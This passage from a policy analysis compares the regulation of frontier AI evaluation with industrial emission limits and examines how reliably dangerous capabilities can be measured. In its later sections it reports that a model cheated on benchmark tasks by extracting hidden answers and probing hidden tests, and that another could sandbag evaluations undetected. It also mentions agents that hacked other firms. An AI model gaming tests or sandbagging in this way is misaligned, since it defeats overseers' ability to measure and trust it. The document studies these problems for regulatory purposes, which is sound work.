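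Suppose the reference model scores 40, 55 and 62 on three such benchmarks. A new model that scores 39, 55 and 60 passes this part of the comparison. One that scores 39, 55 and 70 fails unless the signatory can show that the increase is minor and doesn't materially raise the risk. A model that meets all the conditions needs no external evaluation for that risk. Otherwise, it must go through the full process to reach the market.

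The scores therefore determine how much scrutiny a model gets, unlike an emission limit, which no plant may exceed. The reference can also become more capable over time. Any model can serve as a reference once it has completed the full process and its developer has judged its risks acceptable, provided that the AI Office has received its report and nobody has reasonable grounds to doubt the judgement. This comparison can thus become more permissive as models improve, whereas reviews of BAT conclusions tend to make emission levels stricter as techniques improve.

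### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, relies almost entirely on the management approach. According to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework that describes how they approach the use of national and international standards and of best practices the industry agrees on. This wording doesn't oblige them to adopt any particular standard.

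SB 53 also requires the framework to cover how the developer assesses whether a model has reached dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties. The state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. But as with the meat plans, a cautious company that promises a lot risks more violations than one that promises little. The law's figures define its scope. For example, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

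In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California laws on the people who check AI models, on the same day, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates a status for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The law expressly does not require companies to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit in order to develop or deploy AI in California.

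The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements and criteria. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The statute sets no test or score, so two verifiers could in principle be recognized with different methods. Each would have to publish summaries of its methods in annual reports to the agency and the legislature, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

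Companies may pay their verifiers at market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive for a favourable report. A company can still choose a verifier with a reputation for leniency, which was part of the problem with building certifiers in New Zealand. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under one of the identified standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

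AB 1405 covers only the auditors, creating a state registry for them with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The same agency will run the registry, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. Registration has a similar purpose to the accreditation of emissions laboratories, but an accredited laboratory applies a reference method that exists independently of it, and California's AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent.

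New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, whereas outside checks are voluntary under SB 813. But an auditor who only checks that a developer followed its own protocol can give a clean report even if the protocol tests for very little.

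Six companies also made promises at national level when they signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Management rules ordinarily use these tools, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that abandons them breaks no law.

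### The missing standards

The AI Act refers to "standardised protocols" for model evaluation, but these barely exist. An emissions laboratory can usually use an EN or ISO standard to measure common pollutants, whereas a search for standards on dangerous capabilities in AI models turns up little that a court could treat as a settled method.

CEN and CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, have a joint committee on AI, but its main task has been to support the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which are separate from Article 55. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, including responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits, but a company could meet all of these without learning whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

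The voluntary guidance from NIST and NAAIMES comes closer to what is needed because it covers the tests themselves. A provider could cite this guidance as evidence of good practice, but following it doesn't create the legal presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised European standard.

The AI Office may set the standard in practice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German news site Heise. If the AI Office discloses the methods it uses there, providers would have good reason to copy them, but full disclosure would also let developers train their models for the test.

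### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office started with formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

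One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office has begun by asking companies how they evaluate, which is natural because the law doesn't require particular scores and most of what the office can check is process.

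In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) had hacked other firms. Both companies have signed the Code (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has ruled on this reading. If the lawyers are right, the Act might not cover an evaluation that goes badly wrong before a model's release.

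The dispute also reveals a difference from emissions monitoring, which doesn't add to the pollution it measures. A hacking test gives a model tools and a reason to attack, and it can cause damage if the model reaches systems outside the test environment. Rules on evaluation methods may therefore have to protect outsiders from the test as well as make its results comparable. The Code already lists sandboxes, isolated environments for running a model, among its security measures.

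So far, the reported actions are requests and an investigation. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a completed Commission evaluation under Article 92. It is too early to know how demanding terms like "adequate" and "state of the art" will be in practice.

### The instruments compared

The EU and Californian instruments described here set no numerical limit on a model's dangerous capabilities and no numerical standard for the quality of an evaluation, such as a maximum uncertainty or a minimum chance of detecting a dangerous ability. The measures in New York and Illinois and the White House accord also appear to rely on protocols, audits and controls. The numbers that do exist determine which models a law covers, set deadlines, or indicate how much effort is enough. The benchmark comparison in the Code comes closest to a capability limit, but it only determines whether a model qualifies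 for lighter treatment.

| Instrument | Technique rule | Performance rule | Management rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Standardised, state-of-the-art protocols; adversarial testing | Mitigation of systemic risks, with no stated level | Risk assessment, documentation, incident reports |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Open-ended testing; external evaluators, with exceptions | Valid and reproducible tests; elicitation that matches misusers | Framework, self-set risk tiers, Model Reports |
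| California SB 53 | – | – | Developers publish and follow a framework |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | – | – | Criteria and annual reports for recognised verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | – | – | Registry and standards of conduct for auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | – | – | Published safety protocols, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | – | – | Annual audits from 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | – | – | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee |

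## What could stand in for an emission level in AI

NOx emissions from a coal boiler have a unit and a point of measurement, and techniques can lower them. Enough comparable boilers run well to give a range of emission levels, and lower emissions mean less harm. Five quantities might serve the same purpose in AI: a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, the computing power used to train it, the estimated risk of harm, the failure rate of its safeguards, and the quality of the evaluation.

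Nobody appears to have published a proposal to regulate AI models through best available techniques. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions the "best available technology", but only in a list of criteria that other fields use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The comparison here therefore seems to be new and untested by critics.

### Capability scores and thresholds

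The obvious candidate is a capability score, such as the number of practice networks out of fifty that a model breaks into. It has a unit of sorts, but it has no fixed point of measurement like the mouth of a chimney. The score depends on the model, the test harness and the amount of elicitation, so a law would have to specify all three before two scores could be compared. Emission levels need reference conditions too, so this objection isn't fatal.

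A bigger problem is that developers usually want capability, whereas power stations have no use for NOx. Skill at finding security flaws, for example, is part of what AI companies sell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a product that scans customers' code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. An attacker could use the same skill to break in. Developers can lower a hacking score, for instance by removing relevant material from the training data, but they would probably lose some of the useful ability too.

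This also makes it harder to derive a range by the same procedure. The working group for coal boilers looks for plants with low NOx emissions and asks how they achieve them. A group that looked for models with low hacking scores would mostly find weak models, which would teach it little about safety, and it could miss the most careful developer, whose model might well have the highest score in the industry.

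Developers therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards, rather than limits that a capability must stay below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, according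 to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The Critical level thus works like the 50-megawatt threshold for large combustion plants, where crossing the threshold is allowed but triggers stricter rules. If the Critical level had been an emission limit, OpenAI would have had to reduce Astra's hacking ability before releasing it.

A figure in megawatts is much easier to establish than the conditions in these policies, which developers state in words. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 level for chemical and biological weapons if it could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside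 assessment, discusses how far the CB-2 finding depends on labor-intensive evaluations.

Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, criticised AI risk management for relying on "a loosely defined state or condition", possibly followed by an equally loose response. Words such as "many" and "meaningfully" deserve this criticism, but they do less damage in a trigger than in a ceiling, because a developer in doubt can apply the stricter safeguards. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it treated as having CB-1 capabilities and gave the same chemical and biological protections as an earlier model. A regulator who wants to fine a company for exceeding a ceiling, however, has to prove the breach.

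### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of the five to measure. In the World Economic Forum article *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) points out that cloud providers already meter and bill for computing, and compares verifying it to measuring carbon emissions at the smokestack.

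The proposal copies the EU's carbon market, not its emission levels. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits for the compute they used. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier that raised or lowered the number of permits required. In an invented example, a run of 100 units would require 80 permits for a developer with good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, but 150 for one with a multiplier of 1.5. Developers could therefore save money by improving their safeguards.

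Compute, however, is like the coal that goes into a boiler, not the carbon dioxide that leaves the smokestack and does the damage. Measuring the coal works almost as well as measuring the carbon dioxide, because a tonne of a given coal releases a nearly fixed amount of the gas, but the danger per unit of compute is not fixed. When developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, the measured figure halves but the model is just as dangerous.

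Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm", and the multiplier is supposed to correct for this. But the multiplier comes from an evaluation of the model and its safeguards, so the scheme still depends on someone doing that evaluation well.

A working group couldn't derive a compute level from good practice either, since using less compute doesn't by itself make a developer safer. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. They would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations already works roughly this way.

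### Estimated risk of harm

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold refers to what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues draw this distinction because harm depends on more than a model's ability. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent may pose a high risk if anyone can use it and buy the ingredients, but the same capability may pose a low risk if only vetted scientists can use the model and suppliers check their customers.

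Other industries have numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Estimated risk has obvious advantages as a substitute for an emission level. It tracks harm by definition, any effective safeguard lowers it, and in its simplest form a risk threshold leaves the developer free to choose among safeguards. It also has a unit, such as expected deaths per year. But no instrument measures it, so an analyst has to calculate it from assumptions. Suppose 200 groups a year try to misuse a model, each has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and each group that gets past them has a 2% chance of carrying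 out an attack. The estimate is then 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 attacks a year. If the 2% should have been 0.2%, the true figure is 0.02 attacks a year, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

A company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer a lower estimate of its risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold, and that reliable methods for estimating risks are lacking. Regulators also cannot identify good performers from which to derive a range, because nobody can count the attacks that a company's safeguards have prevented.

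Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds ideal but immature, and suggest using them for now to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would be unacceptable without further safeguards. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) make much the same criticism in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and add that a safeguard is hard to justify or calibrate if it isn't tied to a specific way harm could occur.

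### The rate at which safeguards fail

Suppose the public gets a model with strict filters on questions about hacking, and vetted security researchers get the same model with looser filters. With the filters off, both versions break into 40 of the 50 practice networks, because they are the same model. With the filters on, 1,000 harmful requests produce 10 usable answers from the public version and 300 from the researchers' version. The two versions have the same capability score, although the researchers' version gives far more help to someone with bad intentions.

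Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a real pair of this kind, with identical weights. Fable 5.1, the general release, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations.

The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer behaves much like an emission. It has a definite point of measurement, where an answer leaves the developer's systems and reaches the user, after every filter has done its work. Developers have no wish for a high failure rate, and they have several techniques for lowering it. OpenAI combines refusal training with classifiers, which are programs that screen exchanges for signs of misuse, and with action against threats it detects later. In its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to do what it should refuse, Astra refused 91.5%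 of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. (The figures seem to cover only the models' own refusals, so other safeguards might have stopped some of the rest.)

A failure rate depends heavily on which requests the testers include. Suppose 100 skilled attempts produce 20 harmful answers, a failure rate of 20%. If the developer adds 900 clumsy requests that any model would refuse, the rate falls to 2%, even though skilled attackers succeed as often as before. Boiler operators could similarly lower their measured emissions by diluting the flue gas with clean air, which EU law counters with a reference oxygen content. A rule for AI would need something similar, such as a reference set of attacks or a stated amount of effort by skilled attackers. A reference set would need regular updates, since developers could train their models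 to refuse exactly those attacks.

Averages are less informative for AI failures than for NOx emissions. If a boiler's emission controls fail for an hour, the damage is roughly an hour's worth of extra pollution. A jailbreak that works once may work every time, and whoever finds it can share it. A failure rate of 0.1% could consist of scattered failures that nobody can reproduce or, much more dangerously, of one jailbreak that works reliably.

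A developer could also reach a failure rate of zero by making its model refuse everything. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless requests, and OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A limit on failures would therefore need a second limit on wrongly refused requests, much as the BAT conclusions for coal boilers set one level for NOx and another for the ammonia that escapes when operators reduce NOx.

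Some harm never passes through the developer's filters. If thieves copy the weights, or the developer publishes them, other people can run the model on their own computers. OpenAI also has to guard against unauthorised actions by the model, which can happen during internal development, before there are any customers. These dangers are more like dust blowing off an open heap than gas leaving a chimney, and for sources like the heap, the US Clean Air Act lets the regulator prescribe a technique instead of a numerical limit.

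There are also probably too few comparable good performers to derive a range. Few companies protect models as capable as Astra, and the models change every few months. Each company can also choose its own attacks for testing, and Astra's 8.5% isn't comparable with a figure from a different set of attacks. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would help. A small number of companies needn't rule out a level, since even a single plant can be enough evidence for a BAT, but AI companies would have to share details of their safeguards for anyone to judge whether the rest of the sector could use them.

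### The quality of the evaluation

Suppose two evaluators test the same model. The weak evaluator has two days, a basic harness and a version that refuses most hacking requests, and reports that the model broke into 5 of the 50 networks. The strong evaluator has a month, better tools and a version without refusals, and reports 35. A gap of this kind is realistic. Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release* cites a study in which a team of AI agents achieved a 4.3-fold improvement over single agents on a test of cyber vulnerabilities. If the legal ceiling were 10 networks, the model would pass with the weak evaluator and fail with the strong one, even though the model and its users' safety were the same in both cases.

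An evaluation is like a chimney's monitor rather than its filter. A better monitor doesn't reduce emissions, and if the old one was missing some of the dust, the reading goes up. Letting developers choose between refusal training and access limits is like letting a power station choose between burners and a catalyst, whereas letting them choose the harness and the number of attempts is more like letting it pick whichever laboratory method gives the lower reading for hydrogen chloride.

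Unlike flue gas, an AI model can respond to being measured, so the comparison with an emissions monitor fails in this respect. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Volkswagen's engineers had to write special software to make cars behave differently during emissions tests.

Evaluation quality could still have its own performance level. A natural measure would be the probability that a test exposes a dangerous ability if the model has one. An organiser could estimate this by giving evaluators models with hidden abilities that the organiser already knows about, much as an operator checks a monitor with gas of known concentration. Better elicitation and fuller access would raise the probability, and results from several teams would show what good evaluators achieve.

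*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a related condition for risk thresholds: they should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed them. Agreement is useful but not enough, because two weak evaluators could agree on 5 networks and both be wrong. A level based on agreement between evaluators would correspond to the EU's maximum measurement uncertainty, not the BAT-AEL, because it would limit measurement error rather than emissions.

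| Candidate | Unit and point of measurement | Can techniques improve it? | Comparable good performers | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Tasks solved; no fixed point, depends on harness and elicitation | Yes, usually at the cost of useful ability | A low score mostly indicates a weak model | Shows what harm is possible |
| Training compute | Operations, metered in the data centre | Yes, without making the model safer | Low use isn't good practice | Weak |
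| Estimated risk | Expected harm per year; calculated, not measured | Yes | No record to compare | Direct, if the estimate is right |
| Safeguard failure rate | Share of harmful requests answered, where answers reach the user | Yes | Few, without a common test | Fairly close for misuse through the developer's service |
| Evaluation quality | Chance of exposing an ability, in tests with known abilities | Yes | Possible, if teams test the same models | Only through the decisions based on it |

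### Good practice and acceptable harm

A BAT-AEL records what good plants achieve, which may not be enough to protect the people who live nearby. The Industrial Emissions Directive protects them separately, through environmental quality standards, which apply in the surroundings rather than at the chimney. One such standard limits the yearly average of nitrogen dioxide in outdoor air. Under Article 18, if meeting a standard takes stricter conditions than the best available techniques can achieve, the authority must add further measures to the permit. For example, ten boilers in a narrow valley might all emit 65 mg/Nm³, the strict end of their range, and still leave the air too dirty. The authority could then restrict their operating hours.

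AI would need a backstop of this kind even more, because the best existing safeguards may not be good enough. If the leading companies' safeguards failed against 2–8% of skilled attacks, a level based on good practice would be 2–8%, whether a failure led to a few more phishing emails or a biological weapon. A regulator could partly address this by using capability thresholds to require lower failure rates from more capable models, as the BAT conclusions set different NOx ranges for boilers of different sizes. But the ranges would still be based only on what developers had achieved.

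Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers also make relative comparisons, but some compare a new model with human performance and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if these baselines keep shifting, total risk could rise gradually without anyone noticing. A BAT-type level would be more stable than a baseline each company chooses for itself, but it wouldn't limit total risk either, because the number of dangerous answers could grow with the number of users even if every company met the level.

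Risk thresholds could supply the missing limit. According to Koessler and colleagues, many industries use two. A risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable. Firms must make a risk between the two as low as reasonably practicable, which typically means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues add that, in theory, other criteria could apply in this middle band. A requirement to match the safeguards of the best developers would fit there, and the upper threshold would serve the same purpose as Article 18 does for clean air.

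Someone would still have to choose the upper threshold. Participants in discussions at the AI Action Summit, summarised in the OECD.AI post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recognised that this involves value judgements about how safe is safe enough, and that expressing a threshold as a probability can conceal those judgements. Air-quality standards involve such judgements too, but a measuring station can show whether the air meets the standard. Nothing comparable measures the combined danger from all the AI models in use, so regulators would have to rely on estimates like the 0.2 attacks a year.

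## How well dangerous capabilities can be measured

A numerical level for AI would need a measurement that competent evaluators can repeat and that tracks the harm in question. Several evaluations from 2026 show how far current measurements are from meeting these requirements, because the evaluators reported how much their results depended on their own choices. Some of the tests cover programming, mathematics or puzzles, which aren't dangerous in themselves, but they use similar harnesses and scoring to tests of hacking, so they are prone to the same errors.

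### How to count cheating

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, expresses ability in software work as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has about 230 tasks, which would take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

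p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the model would complete half of 12-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 1.2 hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The time horizon depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts:

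| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring attempts that involve cheating has a drawback. Counting them as failures understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes treats skill at cheating as skill at the task, though this may be the right choice in a hacking evaluation, where breaking into the scoring system is itself evidence of hacking ability.

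METR considered none of the three values robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. If a law had set a ceiling of 40 hours, the model would have complied under METR's standard method and exceeded it under both alternatives. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a fixed rule for counting cheating would not by itself make the measurement robust.

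### Statistical choices

The fitted curve is another source of error. In March 2026, METR corrected its fitting method, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Even with the correction, a model's time horizon can fall when its performance improves. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, although it sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell to 9 hours, because the curve became steeper once the data no longer included failures on easy tasks. A regulator would struggle to defend such a measure in court.

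The choice of tasks has a larger effect, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to its March analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

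Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR's analyst tried gave results within the published confidence intervals, so the intervals seem to reflect the error fairly. They are also very wide. In January 2026, one of the original research's main authors wrote on METR's website that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

### The harness and the computing budget

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can matter. It consists of simple games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from the benchmark's organisers, gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC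 Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Second score divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 1.7 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 2.7 |

No simple equation, like the one boiler operators use to correct for oxygen, could convert these scores from one harness to the other, because the factor in the last column varies from 1.6 to 5.6 for a single model. It would presumably differ for another model too. An evaluator who wants the score under other conditions has to repeat the test.

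ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. For a dangerous capability, the second measurement usually matters more, because people who misuse a model may have those features too. Cost would not have stopped them here, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

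The two conditions are easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison itself. Some of the gap was due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra also suggest that the harness affects scores.

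The computing budget has a similar effect. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can read and write during a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates an 80% time horizon for hacking tasks, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the most capable models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

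A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. In an earlier analysis, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If that amount were 5 percentage points (an invented figure), raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 22 points. Adding another 22 points would take a budget of a billion tokens.

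*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect more broadly, with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models worked on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. The models had 5–30 million tokens per run and could submit up to 999 answers. They learned whether each answer was correct in one condition and received only an acknowledgement in the other.

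Larger budgets substantially improved results in several fields, including hacking and mathematics, and newer models scored higher at large budgets. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate the newest models most. But AISI reports that on medical questions every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

Feedback on correctness also raised some scores, so a safety test has to match the feedback a real attacker would get. Someone who breaks into a computer knows at once that it worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not find out for days. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, the same for every benchmark, and describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

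AISI usually limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tests their cyber capabilities. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this limit makes results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Emission law doesn't have this trade-off, because converting readings to 6% oxygen makes them comparable without hiding any of the pollution.

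### Faulty test items

A test can also score answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that experts had already checked. OpenAI audited 138 of them that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they found. In 59.4% of the audited problems, faults in the tests or the problem description made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required particular details of the code and so rejected working solutions.

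So about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, even if the 362 that OpenAI did not audit were all sound. If nobody could solve any of the 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. McFadyen and colleagues had used 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A model's score on such a benchmark may level off because the remaining tasks are broken, rather than because the model has reached the limit of its ability.

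Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, but these had errors too. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, followed in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, scores rose across the board but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

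Faults of this kind are worrying in safety tests because they tend to make a model look less capable. Outsiders found or confirmed many of them only because the benchmarks are widely used and people had reason to question the scores. A biological weapons test that only a few people are allowed to see gets less scrutiny, and those people would probably welcome a surprisingly low score rather than question it.

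### Ten attempts at one network

An attack on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10.

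Ten attempts are too few to show that a result of 6 successes reflects a higher true success rate than a result of 3. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6, so a true rate of 50% is consistent with both results.

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so comparing the counts directly is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split their 9 successes in 20 total attempts at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could take more than 8 billion tokens.

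AISI had other reasons to think the newer version was stronger. That version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. The number of completed steps is also informative. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model at the time averaged 16. But a model stuck at step 10 may never get to try step 11, so the steps are not independent tests.

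The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how awkward such counts would be to use in law. Digital Today reported that the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's assessment, while AISI's later post gives 3 of 10. The difference is statistically negligible, but under a legal limit of 25%, the model would comply at 2 of 10 and be in breach at 3 of 10.

More attempts would narrow the interval for The Last Ones but would not show how the model performs on other networks. Both of AISI's simulations lack active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

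### What a clean record can prove

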